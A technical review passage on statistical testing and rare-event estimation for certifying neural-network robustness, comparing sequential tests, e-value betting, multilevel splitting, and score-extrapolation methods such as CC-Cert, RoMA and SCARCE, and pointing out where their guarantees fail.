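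Halving does help when p is far above θ and the tolerance is narrow. In the PROVERO paper's worked example, θ = 0.1, η = 0.001, δ = 0.01 and the true p is 0.3. PROVERO returns "No" after 4,246 samples because one of the wide refuting intervals is enough to decide. A direct TESTER call takes 4.6 million samples. An exact test with a fixed plan takes about two million, or about 650,000 if it stops as soon as the failures exceed the number allowed. Wald's test would still be expected to finish sooner than PROVERO, after about 2,100 samples.

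Published savings of this kind are hard to compare across tools. Zhao's survey lists fifteen papers on evaluating probabilistic robustness, including PROVERO, and notes that the field has no benchmark for such methods, so every team picks its own baseline.

### Adaptive bounds in PRoA

*PRoA*, the method Zhang and colleagues applied to rotations, blur and colour changes, uses the second repair. After each batch of perturbations, it computes the observed failure rate and the two-sided form of the adaptive margin, which has 24 in place of 12. The image passes if the rate plus the margin is at most θ, and fails if the rate minus the margin is above θ. If the samples run out before either happens, PRoA reports that it cannot verify the image. This third outcome is a sensible addition because running out of samples isn't evidence of a high p.

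PRoA counts some perturbations as failures even when they do not change the label. A perturbation counts as a failure if it moves any class's softmax score by at least half the gap between the original image's two highest scores. If those scores are 50% and 40%, a perturbation that raises the top score to 60% is a failure, even though it widens that class's lead. The certificates remain valid because smaller changes cannot alter the label, but some images will be denied certificates because of harmless changes.

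The margin is wide at the confidence levels Zhang and colleagues chose. For θ = 5% and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the formula above requires 6,913 samples to pass an image with no failures. A fixed-sample Hoeffding bound, also two-sided, would require 4,744, and the zero-failure rule 449. With their CIFAR-10 cap of 10,000 samples, the margin never falls below 4.2 percentage points, so an image whose observed failure rate stays between about 0.8% and 9.2% gets no verdict. Of 500 images they tested against changes in brightness and contrast, only 14 reached the cap.

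On ImageNet, early stopping usually did not save time. Zhang and colleagues tested four networks on seven kinds of perturbation and compared PRoA with two fixed-sample methods. PRoA was slower than both in 22 of the 28 combinations, which they attributed to error bounds that are not tight enough. It was the fastest in all four blur experiments, where most images failed clearly, because the bound can reject an image after about 19 samples if every perturbation fails. For ResNetV2-50, PRoA used an average of 2,420 samples per image for blur and 5,820 for rotation. PRoA also certified more images than either fixed-sample method in most combinations.

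### Planned looks in ProTIP

Sampling takes more computation when each trial is itself an experiment. *ProTIP* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) tests text-to-image models, which produce a different image each time even for the same prompt. These models output no label that could change, so to find out whether a typing error matters, ProTIP generates many images from the original prompt and from the misspelt one, scores how well each image matches the original text, and tests whether the second group scores lower. This test is a single trial within a larger test, and ProTIP corrects for early stopping differently in each.

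The inner test divides its allowed error among five planned looks at the data, a standard design in clinical trials. The chance of wrongly declaring a harmless typo harmful is at most 1.5% by the first look, and 2.6%, 3.5%, 4.3% and 5% by the later ones. At each look the test can stop for efficacy, when the scores have clearly dropped, or for futility, when a clear drop has become unlikely. The test needs at most 118 images, compared with 77 for a fixed-size test with the same power. On average it needs about 45 if the typo is harmless and 61 if it lowers the scores by half a standard deviation.

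The inner test made most of its decisions early. For one prompt with 400 random misspellings, it classified 347 of the misspellings as harmless, 246 of them at the first look. Overall, it made 97% of its "harmless" decisions and 68% of its "harmful" decisions before the last look.

The outer test applies the adaptive Hoeffding inequality to these verdicts. In one example, the requirement was that at least 80% of misspellings be harmless, and ProTIP confirmed it after 78 misspellings. Zhang and colleagues compare this with a fixed Hoeffding test that used 200. They also show that a fixed test with 100 gives much the same result, while one with 50 wrongly reported a failure. For the same number of samples, they prove, the adaptive margin is always wider than Hoeffding's. The advantage of the adaptive test is that the user doesn't have to guess in advance how many samples will be enough.

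ProTIP's outer bound does not account for errors in the inner test, which misses a drop of half a standard deviation 30% of the time. The bound therefore applies to the share of misspellings that the inner test would call harmless, which may be noticeably higher than the share that are harmless. ProTIP also reports "fail" when its budget runs out, whereas PRoA would report that it cannot verify.

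### Drawing networks instead of perturbations

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single set of values. Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, estimated the probability that a network drawn from this distribution has an adversarial example near a given input. Each trial draws one set of weights and then either runs a verifier, which searches the whole perturbation set, or attacks the drawn network. This probability differs from p because the network is random rather than the perturbation. It is still estimated from repeated trials, and keeping their number low is useful when each one runs a verifier.

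Estimating the probability to within 7.5 percentage points, with at most a 7.5% chance of a larger error, takes 292 draws under a fixed-sample bound. Massart's bound requires fewer when the probability is near 0 or 1, but it depends on that unknown probability. The sequential scheme therefore computes a 95% confidence interval after every draw, puts the value in the interval that requires the most draws into Massart's formula, and stops once it has made that many draws. The interval uses 5 points of the allowed 7.5% chance of error, leaving 2.5 for the estimate. At most 171 draws suffice if the interval lies entirely below 10%, and at most 181 if it lies above 90%. Between about 23% and 79%, the scheme saves no draws and uses all 292.

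The algorithm recomputes the interval after every draw and uses it to decide when to stop, but Cardelli and colleagues' argument covers only an interval computed once, after a fixed number of draws. They do not address this problem, and the algorithm does not correct for the repeated checks. The true error may well stay below 7.5%, since Massart's bound is conservative, but their argument doesn't establish that.

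### Betting against a high failure probability

Newer methods replace the fixed-sample bound. One family uses confidence sequences, in which the tester computes an interval after each sample and, with probability 1 − δ, all the intervals contain the true value. The adaptive Hoeffding inequality gives one such sequence. Kuchibhotla and Zheng (2020) used Bentkus's inequality to construct a sequence for bounded quantities and showed that it is tighter than those built from Hoeffding's, Bernstein's and Bennett's inequalities. Some work on randomized smoothing also uses confidence sequences.

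The other family treats a test as a series of bets. To test the claim that p is at least 1%, the tester starts with one unit of money and, before each perturbation, bets that the label will not change, at odds that would be fair if p were exactly 1%. If the claim is true, the tester cannot expect to gain, and by a 1939 theorem of Ville, the probability that the money ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The tester's money is called an e-process, which is a non-negative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 whenever one stops, as long as the claim is true. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses this bound to let an auditor choose both the next test and when to stop based on earlier results.

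The tester chooses how much to bet. Staking everything each time multiplies the money by 1/0.99 when the label survives and reduces it to zero when it doesn't. A single failure therefore ends the test, and the money reaches 1,000 after 688 clean samples, so this strategy is exactly the zero-failure rule for δ = 0.1%. A more careful tester could bet as if p were 0.1%. A surviving label then multiplies the money by 0.999/0.99, and a failure divides it by ten. A clean run takes 764 samples to reach 1,000, and each failure adds only about 255. If the network's p is in fact 0.1%, this test eventually certifies it, after about 1,025 samples on average. The fixed plan that almost always passes such a network takes about 2,400 samples.

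A bad guess can keep a network that meets the threshold from passing. If the true p is 0.5%, half the threshold, the careful tester's money shrinks on average, and the network will probably never pass. The usual remedy is to adjust the bets as results come in, which is valid as long as each bet depends only on earlier outcomes. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) states this condition for bets on whether a language model's next answer will agree with a given one. In that paper's setting, betting is preferable to Wald's test because the hypotheses change with the data, which Wald's guarantee does not cover. When a single threshold is fixed beforehand, this advantage disappears, and Wald's ratio is itself the running total of a bet with constant stakes.

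*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains that the tester can also combine evidence in this form by multiplying the factors from successive rounds. The product remains valid even when the tester uses the results to decide when to stop, which would invalidate ordinary p-values.

The sceptic's claim has to hold for each trial given all the earlier ones. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* gives the extreme counterexample, a series in which every trial has the right success rate but all the outcomes are identical. A faulty random number generator that repeats one perturbation would produce such a series. At p = 1%, the label would survive every trial with probability 99%, and the tester's winnings would keep growing even though the trials amount to a single observation. Fixed-sample bounds fail in the same way.

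A certificate obtained by betting is also permanent. In a test by its developers, that paper's software kept a process certified after 340 failures in a row. This is harmless for a fixed network and a fixed perturbation distribution, because p does not change and the error level already covers certificates issued wrongly by chance. If p can change, the guarantee is weaker. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) allows for such changes and guarantees, with confidence 1 − δ, only that the probability in question was below its threshold at some moment before the certificate was issued.

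## Estimating very rare failures

Every method so far counts failures. If the failure probability is p, the first failure takes 1/p runs on average. At a million runs per second, that is about 17 minutes for p = 10⁻⁹ and more than eleven days for p = 10⁻¹². A single failure is also weak evidence about the size of p. After n runs, the relative error of the estimate (its standard deviation divided by p) is √((1 − p)/(np)), so reaching 10% takes about 100/p runs. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, call this much computation prohibitive for probabilities around 10⁻⁹.

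Rare-event methods need fewer runs than plain counting because they use class scores, which show how close each perturbation came to changing the label and not just whether it did. Multi-level splitting uses the margin score s(x) to approach failures in stages, while other methods extrapolate from the scores of perturbations that did not fail. Unlike plain counting, both approaches assume that these scores carry information about the failures. This assumption can be wrong. If a network fails on a set of perturbations with probability 1/n, there is a 37% chance that n random runs will all miss that set, and the scores outside it may give no indication that it exists.

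### Multi-level splitting

Splitting goes back to a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris on particle transmission, and Webb and colleagues adapted it to neural networks. Choose a series of levels for the margin score, −∞ = L₀ < L₁ < … < L_K = 0. A perturbation that changes the label has passed every level on the way to 0, so

p = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ 0 | s ≥ L_{K−1}).

Twelve factors of 0.1 multiply to 10⁻¹², yet a tester can estimate each factor from a few thousand samples. For a given number of levels, the estimate is most precise when the factors are equal, as *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) explains. Nobody knows in advance which levels achieve this, so the adaptive version sets them as it goes:

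1. Draw N perturbations from the perturbation distribution and compute their margin scores.
2. Set the next level at the score that a share ρ of the samples reach, typically the top tenth. If that score is above 0, use 0 instead. Multiply the running estimate of p by the share of samples at or above the level.
3. Discard the samples below the level and copy randomly chosen survivors until there are N samples again.
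4. Move each sample by M small random steps that keep it at or above the level.
5. Return to step 2 with the new samples, unless the level has reached 0.

Step 4 is necessary because identical copies add no new information. It uses the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample from a distribution that one cannot draw from directly. The algorithm proposes a small random change to the perturbation. With uniform noise, it accepts the change if the result is in the perturbation set and has a margin score at or above the level, and otherwise leaves the sample where it was. With other distributions, it also compares densities and sometimes rejects a move to a less likely perturbation. After enough moves, a copy barely depends on where it started and behaves like a fresh draw from the perturbations above the level. Webb and colleagues adjust the step size so that the algorithm accepts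 roughly 23% of the proposed changes.

If no perturbation can change the label, the level never reaches 0. It slowly rises towards the highest score any perturbation attains, while the running estimate drops tenfold at every level. Webb and colleagues therefore added a floor, P_min, and their algorithm stops and reports zero once the estimate falls below it. When they compared their estimates with certificates computed from the weights, they set the floor at e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹.

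Each level takes N × M runs of the network. With N = 10,000 samples and M = 1,000 moves, each level takes 10 million runs, and the 12 levels needed for p = 10⁻¹² take 120 million. Plain sampling would need a trillion runs to produce one failure on average.

### Checking splitting against plain sampling

The most informative test of splitting used a problem with known answers. A small network with six inputs predicts whether two cars on given trajectories will collide, and the benchmark includes 500 properties that the network should satisfy within specified input ranges. The network is small enough to verify exactly, and 172 of the properties can be violated while the other 328 cannot. Webb and colleagues drew inputs uniformly from each range and compared splitting (N = 10,000, M = 1,000, ρ = 0.1) with 10 billion plain samples per property.

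Both methods correctly reported zero for all 328 properties that cannot be violated. Of the 172 properties that can be violated, splitting found violations of all of them, while plain sampling reported zero for 8. Those eight almost certainly have violation probabilities below one in a billion, since 10 billion samples would otherwise have contained about ten violations or more. Where violations were common enough for plain sampling to measure, the two estimates agreed closely. A splitting run typically took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling.

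Webb and colleagues varied the settings on the same benchmark. Changing N between 1,000 and 100,000 made no discernible difference. The share ρ mattered more, because keeping a quarter or half of the samples at each level biased the estimates for the rarer violations. A larger ρ spaces the levels more closely, which in theory should reduce the variance but also requires more rounds of copying and moving. Keeping half the samples takes 3.3 times as many levels as keeping a tenth, so errors from incomplete moves have more chances to build up. Consistent with this, increasing the number of moves from 100 to 1,000 made little difference at ρ = 0.1 but clearly improved the estimates at the larger values of ρ.

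Larger inputs require more moves. Webb and colleagues tested a network with two hidden layers of 256 units on MNIST handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images, using uniform noise within an L∞ radius. On MNIST, 250 moves gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy. CIFAR-10 images have about four times as many values and needed more moves, so the experiments used up to 2,000. Webb and colleagues also tested a DenseNet with about two million parameters on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Only 300 samples fitted into memory at once, but the estimates still agreed with those from plain sampling and took 5 to 15 minutes instead of an hour.

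These checks could only cover failures common enough for plain sampling to find. The DenseNet reference used 5 million samples, so it could not check estimates much below one in a million. Splitting is most useful for estimating the smallest probabilities, but those estimates rest on the assumption that the method continues to work as the radius shrinks. For the image networks, there were no exact verifier results to compare them with.

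### Replacing one sample at a time

The levels are closest together when the algorithm discards only the lowest-scoring sample at each step. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, turned this variant, called "last particle", into a hypothesis test. At each step, the algorithm raises the level to the lowest score among the N samples. It then replaces the lowest-scoring sample with a copy of another one, moves the copy at random while keeping its score above the level, and multiplies the estimate of p by 1 − 1/N.

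If every replacement were an exact, independent draw from the perturbations above the level, the number of replacements needed to reach a failure would follow a Poisson distribution with mean −N ln p. *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptative Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting* (2015) gives the limiting variance, which corresponds to a relative error of about √((−ln p)/N). The table applies this formula to 1,000 particles.

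| Failure probability p | Relative error with 1,000 particles | Expected replacements | Plain samples for the same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 12% | 13,800 | 72 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 14% | 20,700 | 48 billion |
| 10⁻¹² | 17% | 27,600 | 3.6 × 10¹³ |

Making the failure a million times rarer doubles the number of replacements and increases the error only slightly. Even if each replacement takes 1,000 moves, the last row requires about 28 million runs, over a million times fewer than plain sampling. Under the same ideal conditions, keeping the top tenth of 1,000 samples at each level would give an error of about 33% for p = 10⁻¹². However, a graphics processor can move all the samples at once, while the last-particle method makes its replacements one at a time.

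Tit and colleagues test whether p is below a threshold θ without estimating p precisely. They fix a maximum number of replacements and certify the network if no failure has appeared by then. With N = 2, θ = 10⁻³⁰ and an error level δ of 1%, the maximum is 167. A network whose p is exactly 10⁻³⁰ would reach a failure after about 138 replacements on average, and would complete 167 replacements without one only about 1% of the time. With 40 moves per replacement, the test takes fewer than 7,000 runs, compared with 4.6 × 10³⁰ for the zero-failure rule.

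Tit and colleagues describe the guarantee as non-asymptotic, meaning that it holds for any number of particles, even two. However, the calculation assumes independent replacements, and they prove only that the real algorithm approaches this ideal exponentially fast as the number of moves grows. A tester does not know the rate for a given network. With two particles, every replacement starts as a copy of the sole survivor, so independence depends entirely on the moves.

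Tit and colleagues compared their test with the exact verifier ERAN on 225 cases from ACAS Xu, a family of small networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. With θ = 10⁻⁵⁰, N = 2 and 40 moves, the test certified all 107 cases that ERAN had proved safe, but also wrongly certified nine that ERAN had rejected. It made the same decisions in all ten repetitions. Tit and colleagues conclude that θ was not low enough, which would mean that the network does fail in those nine cases, but with a probability below 10⁻⁵⁰.

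That is hard to believe. The networks have five inputs, so a cube of failing inputs with probability 10⁻⁵⁰ would have sides one ten-billionth as long as the allowed ranges. 32-bit arithmetic cannot resolve such distances over most of the range, and a flatter region would be even thinner. It seems more likely that the moves missed larger failure regions, or that ERAN rejected some cases because of rounding errors. Repeating the test ten times does not rule out the first explanation, since the moves could miss the same region every time.

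On ImageNet, Tit and colleagues used θ = 10⁻¹⁵ and 20 moves per replacement. For a ResNet50, the test certified 81% of images at an L∞ radius of 0.02 and 59% at 0.06, with an average of 1,200 to 1,500 runs per image. However, splitting needed hundreds of moves on images with 784 input values, and an ImageNet image has about 150,000. Twenty moves may therefore leave a replacement very similar to its original, in which case the 1% error level would no longer apply.

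### Using the network's gradients

Later work by the same team supports this worry. In *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023) found that splitting with too few moves underestimates failure probabilities, which makes a network look safer than it is. On an MNIST network with a radius of 0.15, Webb and colleagues' algorithm needed about 500 moves per level before its average estimate agreed with a computationally intensive reference simulation.

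Random moves are inefficient because most of them do not bring the sample any closer to a failure. The gradient of the margin score shows which small change to the input raises the score fastest, and the software that trains neural networks can compute it cheaply. A sharp level gives the gradient nothing to work with, since every perturbation above it is equally acceptable. The 2023 method therefore replaces the levels with a gradual weighting. Let V(x) be the distance of the margin score below 0, so that V(x) = max(−s(x), 0), and multiply the density of each perturbation by e^(−βV(x)). At β = 0 this is the original perturbation distribution. As β increases, perturbations far from a failure lose weight, and in the limit only failures remain. For an increasing series of values β₀ = 0, β₁, …, β_K = ∞, the failure probability is again a product:

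p = E₀[e^(−(β₁−β₀)V)] × E₁[e^(−(β₂−β₁)V)] × … × E_{K−1}[e^(−(β_K−β_{K−1})V)],

where E_k is the average over the distribution with weight β_k. The last factor is simply the share of samples that fail. Between steps, the algorithm moves the samples with either Langevin steps, which combine a push along the gradient with random noise, or Hamiltonian steps, which follow the gradient for several stages before accepting or rejecting the result.

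With Hamiltonian steps, 10 moves were enough on the MNIST network, and the estimates varied much less between runs. The comparison counted each gradient as two evaluations of the network to allow for the extra work. Gradients help most when failures are very rare. On a linear model with a known failure probability, their advantage over random moves disappeared at p = 10⁻⁶ given enough computation, but remained clear at 10⁻¹². The simpler Langevin steps did about as well as the Hamiltonian ones.

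Plain splitting failed most seriously on a ResNet18, an ImageNet network with about 11 million parameters, at a radius of 0.01. Webb and colleagues' algorithm wrongly gave an estimate of zero for the failure probability, even with many samples and many moves. The other three samplers, one of which used no gradients, all gave estimates above zero, which they can do only after finding perturbations that change the label.

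Gradient-informed sampling is a white-box method, so it loses the advantage of needing only the network's outputs. Tit and Furon (2024), in *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, go further by using adversarial attacks to locate failures. Their method draws more samples from the vulnerable regions and weights the samples to correct for the oversampling. It depends on the attacks succeeding, and they acknowledge that it cannot handle inputs as large as ImageNet images.

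### Why a reported zero is not a bound

If splitting gives an estimate above zero, it has found at least one perturbation that changes the label. That failure is real even if the moves worked poorly, though the estimated probability may be wrong.

A reported zero has no such backing. Suppose that a network fails in one small region with probability 10⁻⁶, and that margin scores just outside the region are very low. Everywhere else, the scores rise gently towards a maximum of −0.2. With 10,000 initial samples, the chance that any of them lands in the failure region is only about 1%. In the other 99% of runs, the samples climb towards the harmless maximum and cannot reach the failure region by small moves, because low scores surround it. The running estimate falls by a factor of ten per level until it drops below P_min, and the method then reports zero. The zero-failure rule with 6.9 million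 plain samples would miss this network's failures in only about one in a thousand tests.

A tester who does a single run here will almost always get an estimate of zero, even though mathematicians have proved that versions of the splitting estimate are unbiased. The average over all runs is close to the true 10⁻⁶ because the 1% of runs that start with a sample in the failure region give estimates of around 10⁻⁴. Checking whether a handful of repeated runs agree would not reveal the error, because they would probably all give zero.

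In subset simulation, the engineering name for adaptive splitting, samples can become trapped in one part of the input space when there are several failure regions. Kanjilal and Bect (2026) describe this problem in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* and choose the intermediate levels so that samples survive in several directions. This makes the method less likely to miss a failure region, but it still can.

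Webb and colleagues guarantee that when their algorithm stops early, any estimate it would eventually have produced is below P_min, but p itself can still be above P_min. They also acknowledge that the counterexamples may have a total probability below P_min, or even exactly zero. That caveat does not cover the isolated region above, whose probability is far higher than any P_min they used. A tester who needs a certified upper bound on p still has to draw plain samples, and can also use splitting to search for failures.

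### Extrapolating from the scores

Some methods estimate the probability of failure without searching for failures. They measure how much the class scores vary over a few hundred or a few thousand random perturbations, then use that variation to calculate how often an incorrect class would score highest.

Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues (2021), in *CC-Cert*, rely on the same condition as PRoA: the label cannot change while Z, the largest change in any class's softmax score, stays below d, half the gap between the original image's top two scores. The Cramér–Chernoff inequality then limits the failure probability for any t > 0:

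p ≤ P(Z ≥ d) ≤ E[e^(tZ)] / e^(td).

The inequality always holds, but the average E[e^(tZ)] is unknown, so CC-Cert estimates it from samples. It uses 200 perturbations, tries 500 values of t and keeps the lowest bound. It repeats this 30 times, takes the highest of the 30 results and divides by 0.9 to leave a margin for error. With these 6,000 perturbations, Pautov and colleagues certify failure probabilities below 10⁻¹⁰. With the same number of perturbations, the exact binomial bound could not go below about one in a thousand at 99% confidence. They attribute the difference to the extra information in the distribution of Z.

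The step from 6,000 samples to 10⁻¹⁰ relies on a theorem that assumes the distribution of e^(tZ) is positively skewed, with a standard deviation about as large as its mean. Under this assumption, the chance that all 30 estimates are too low is at most 3⁻³⁰. But for large t, the average of e^(tZ) can depend almost entirely on rare large values of Z, which a small sample is likely to miss.

Take an image whose two highest softmax scores are 95% and 5%, so that d = 0.45. Suppose Z is 0.05 for nearly all perturbations, but one in 10,000 flips the label and gives Z = 0.9. There is a 55% chance that 6,000 samples contain no such perturbation. If they contain none, the estimated bound at t = 100 is e⁻⁴⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, although p is 10⁻⁴. With the true average, the best bound over all t would be about 2.6%. The standard deviation of e^(tZ) at t = 100 is about 100 times its mean, and putting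 that ratio into the theorem raises the permitted chance of error to 99%. The tester cannot discover this from samples that include no label-flipping perturbation. Choosing the t with the lowest estimated bound increases the error, because it favours large values of t, where missing a high value of Z distorts the estimate most.

Some of the published certificates appear to be wrong. Pautov and colleagues also tested every image on a grid of transformations, with 20 settings for each parameter. For conventionally trained networks under combined changes of scale and brightness, 10.2% of CIFAR-10 images passed at every grid point, but CC-Cert certified 10.4%. On MNIST the figures were 13.0% and 13.4%. With 500 images per experiment, at least three certified images must have failed somewhere on the grids. These failures do not strictly contradict the certified failure probability of below 10⁻¹⁰,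 but a grid of a few thousand points would be extremely unlikely to hit a failure region that small.

*Towards Compact and Robust DNNs via Compression-aware Sharpness Minimization* (He and Chen, 2026) uses CC-Cert to measure the robustness of networks shrunk to fit on small devices, and reports improvements of up to 42% in "certified robustness". Those certificates depend on the same assumption about rare values.

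*RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) makes a more specific assumption, that the highest softmax score of any wrong class is normally distributed across perturbed images. It records this score for each perturbed image and fits a normal distribution to the results. Levy and Katz count a perturbation as a failure only if a wrong class reaches a chosen score, 60% in their experiments, arguing that a safety-critical system would warn its operator about less confident answers. If the scores have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the estimated failure probability is 1 − Φ((0.6 − μ)/σ).

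Under this definition, an image can get a high robustness score even when many perturbations change its label. In RoMA's worked example, the highest wrong score has a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059, and RoMA gives the image a robustness of 95.91%. A wrong class with more than half of the total softmax score must have the highest score, so the network mislabels this image under roughly half of the perturbations or more. That share is p by this report's definition, whereas RoMA's result implies a failure probability of about 4%.

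The scores usually do not follow a normal distribution. Only 1,282 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images had scores that passed the Anderson–Darling test for normality. When scores fail, RoMA applies a Box–Cox transformation, which raises them to a power chosen to make their distribution more symmetrical, and tests them again. If they fail again, RoMA returns no answer, which happened for 18% of queries in one experiment and about 10% in another.

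Levy and Katz argue that the check guarantees soundness, but it can only detect departures from normality that appear in the sample. If the fitted curve puts the 60% line six standard deviations above the mean, RoMA reports a failure probability of about 10⁻⁹. If one perturbation in 10,000 actually led to an unrelated, confident mistake, a sample of 1,000 would miss all such perturbations about 90% of the time, so RoMA would usually understate the failure probability by a factor of about 100,000.

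Levy and Perl report that when random characters in a sentence change, language models' scores often fail the normality test even after the transformation, so the formal guarantee no longer applies. In two cases where they could compute the exact robustness by brute force, RoMA's estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of it. But the failure rates in those cases were between 5% and 6%, which a few hundred plain samples can measure reasonably well, so the agreement is not evidence that the normal curve is accurate at one in a billion.

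### Learning how close a failure is

Splitting works only if higher scores lead towards failures. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) replaces the usual score with one learned from examples. An encoder, a network that turns each input into a shorter list of numbers, places known failures and normal inputs in different regions. A "ruler" then scores each new input by how close it is to the failures, for example by its distance to their centre. The rest is ordinary splitting, with the top tenth of samples kept at each level.

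On MNIST, SCARCE was far more accurate than a traditional version of subset simulation. The reference estimate used a million plain perturbations of each of 100 images and gave an average failure probability of 0.403%. The five best rulers gave averages between 0.402% and 0.403%, while the traditional method gave 0.96%. SCARCE's mean absolute error was about 400 to 500 times lower, although it used roughly 50% more runs. Wang, Dong and colleagues attribute the traditional method's overestimates to a badly set threshold, so part of this gap reflects a weak baseline.

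A failure probability of 0.4% is high enough to estimate adequately with a few thousand plain samples, so the experiment does not test SCARCE where splitting is necessary. The encoder and ruler also need labelled failures for training, and these are difficult to collect when failures are extremely rare. A ruler trained on one kind of failure may give low scores to another.

SCARCE's second application concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to break its safety rules. Its best ruler came within 2.6% of the reference probabilities on average, but those references had an uncertainty of about 28% either way. The jailbreaks were rare mainly because Wang, Dong and colleagues assumed that few users are attackers. They measured an attack success rate of 5% to 25% and multiplied it by the assumed share of attackers among all users, which was as low as one in 1,000.

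The method has a guarantee based on Ville's theorem, which also underlies the betting tests. With confidence 1 − δ, the estimate is at most 1/δ times the true probability of the event that the ruler defines, whichever level the tester stops at. This requires the estimated share at each level to be, on average, no higher than the true one, which underestimates easily satisfy. The guarantee therefore limits only overestimates. With δ = 1%, an estimate of 10⁻⁶ implies that the probability is at least 10⁻⁸, but a robustness certificate needs an upper limit on the probability.

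## From one input to a population of inputs

A certificate for one photograph does not cover another. An engineer who has to approve a classifier needs a claim about all the inputs it will receive, most of which nobody has seen yet. Sampling can support such claims, because a tester can draw both inputs and perturbations at random. There are several ways to combine these two sources of randomness.

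### Averages, shares and pairs

The simplest global claim concerns the average failure probability over the population. In *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) define the total statistical robustness metric as the probability that a random perturbation of a random input gets a wrong label. They compare the label with the true one because a network that gave every image the same wrong label would otherwise count as perfectly robust. Their metric therefore includes ordinary mistakes, so a network that mislabels 5% of clean images and never changes its answer under perturbation has a metric value of 5%, although its average p is zero. Zhao restates the metric using the network's own prediction, and the calculations below do the same.

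A different claim is that at least a stated share of inputs have a p no higher than a threshold θ. The average p does not determine this share. For example, network A might have a failure probability of 0.5% at every input, while network B fails on half of perturbations at one input in a hundred and never fails at the others. Both networks have an average p of 0.5%.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
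| Average failure probability | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Share of inputs with p at most 1% | 100% | 99% |
| Share of inputs with p at most 0.1% | 0% | 99% |
| Chance that two perturbations of one random input both fail | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 400 |

If the tester draws one perturbation per input, every trial fails with probability 0.5% on either network. The two sets of results then have the same distribution, so no analysis can distinguish A from B. The tester needs at least two perturbations of the same input to detect the difference.

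The average p only loosely limits the share of inputs with a high p. By Markov's inequality, the share with a p of at least θ is at most the average divided by θ. An average of 0.5% therefore allows up to half of all inputs to have a p of 1% or more, or up to 5% to have a p of 10% or more. Conversely, if 99% of inputs have a p of at most 1%, the average can still be as high as 1.99%.

Wang and colleagues observe that a small subset of non-robust inputs typically accounts for most of the average, so real networks seem to be more like B. This makes the average easy to estimate, since large relative errors at the very robust inputs hardly affect it. They found that one perturbation per input was often enough. Each trial then has a yes/no outcome, so if 688 fresh inputs with one perturbation each produce no failures, we can be 99.9% confident that the average is below 1%.

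Which claim matters depends on the use. If every input occurs once and all failures are equally serious, the average gives the expected number of failures. Wang and colleagues discuss a similar case, a network that diagnoses disease from medical images. They prefer a network that withstands 95% of random perturbations overall to one that is adversarially robust on 80% of images but often fooled by noise on the rest. But a network that always fails on 5% of patients and never fails on the others would also score 95%, and repeating the scan would not help those 5%.

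Mangal and colleagues make a third kind of claim, about pairs. Draw two inputs x and x′ independently from the population, and let z(x) be the network's list of outputs. The network passes if

P( ‖z(x′) − z(x)‖ ≤ K‖x′ − x‖ given that ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − θ

for a chosen constant K. This is a probabilistic version of the Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast a function can change. It does not mention labels. If x gets a softmax score of 51% for "cat" and x′ gets 49%, the pair can easily satisfy the condition although the two labels differ. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, raise this objection to Lipschitz bounds in general. Conversely, a pair whose scores for "cat" are 99% and 80% can violate it with no change of label.

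The condition also depends on pairs of inputs that hardly ever occur. Two independently chosen photographs are almost never within a few brightness levels of each other at every pixel, and the pairs that are that close come mainly from regions where inputs are dense, such as clusters of near-duplicates. Mangal and colleagues' checking algorithm first uses the network's weights to find regions that contain every violating pair. It then samples pairs inside those regions and rejects those that are too far apart. For images, it would probably reject nearly all of them.

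### A two-level certificate

To certify a share, the tester samples at two levels. Suppose the tester draws 299 inputs at random and runs a local check on each, and all of them pass. If 1% or more of the population would fail the check, the probability of this result would be at most 0.99²⁹⁹, or 4.95%. The tester can therefore claim with 95% confidence that more than 99% of inputs would pass. This is the zero-failure rule applied to inputs instead of perturbations. To make the same claim while allowing one failing input, the tester needs 473 inputs.

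The local checks are themselves statistical, however, and can be wrong. Suppose each one tests whether p is below 1%, with an error level δ of 0.1%. The claim is about the population, so it does not require all 299 checks to be right. This makes a union bound over the checks unnecessary. That bound would put the chance of at least one wrong pass at up to 30%, which is too high for the certificate to be useful.

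It is better to treat the draw and the check as a single trial. Call an input bad if its p is 1% or more, and let b be the share of bad inputs. A random input passes with probability at most

(1 − b) + bδ = 1 − b(1 − δ).

With b = 1% and δ = 0.1% this is 0.99001, and 0.99001²⁹⁹ is 4.97%. So 299 inputs are still enough. Even with a local error level of 5%, the tester would need only 314.

Wrong rejections are a much bigger problem. A network whose p is 0.1% at every input passes the zero-failure check of 688 perturbations only about half the time, so the chance that it passes at all 299 inputs is about one in 10⁸⁹. Under the plan that allows ten failures in about 2,400 perturbations, the same network passes the whole test about 99% of the time, but the test takes some 720,000 runs rather than 206,000.

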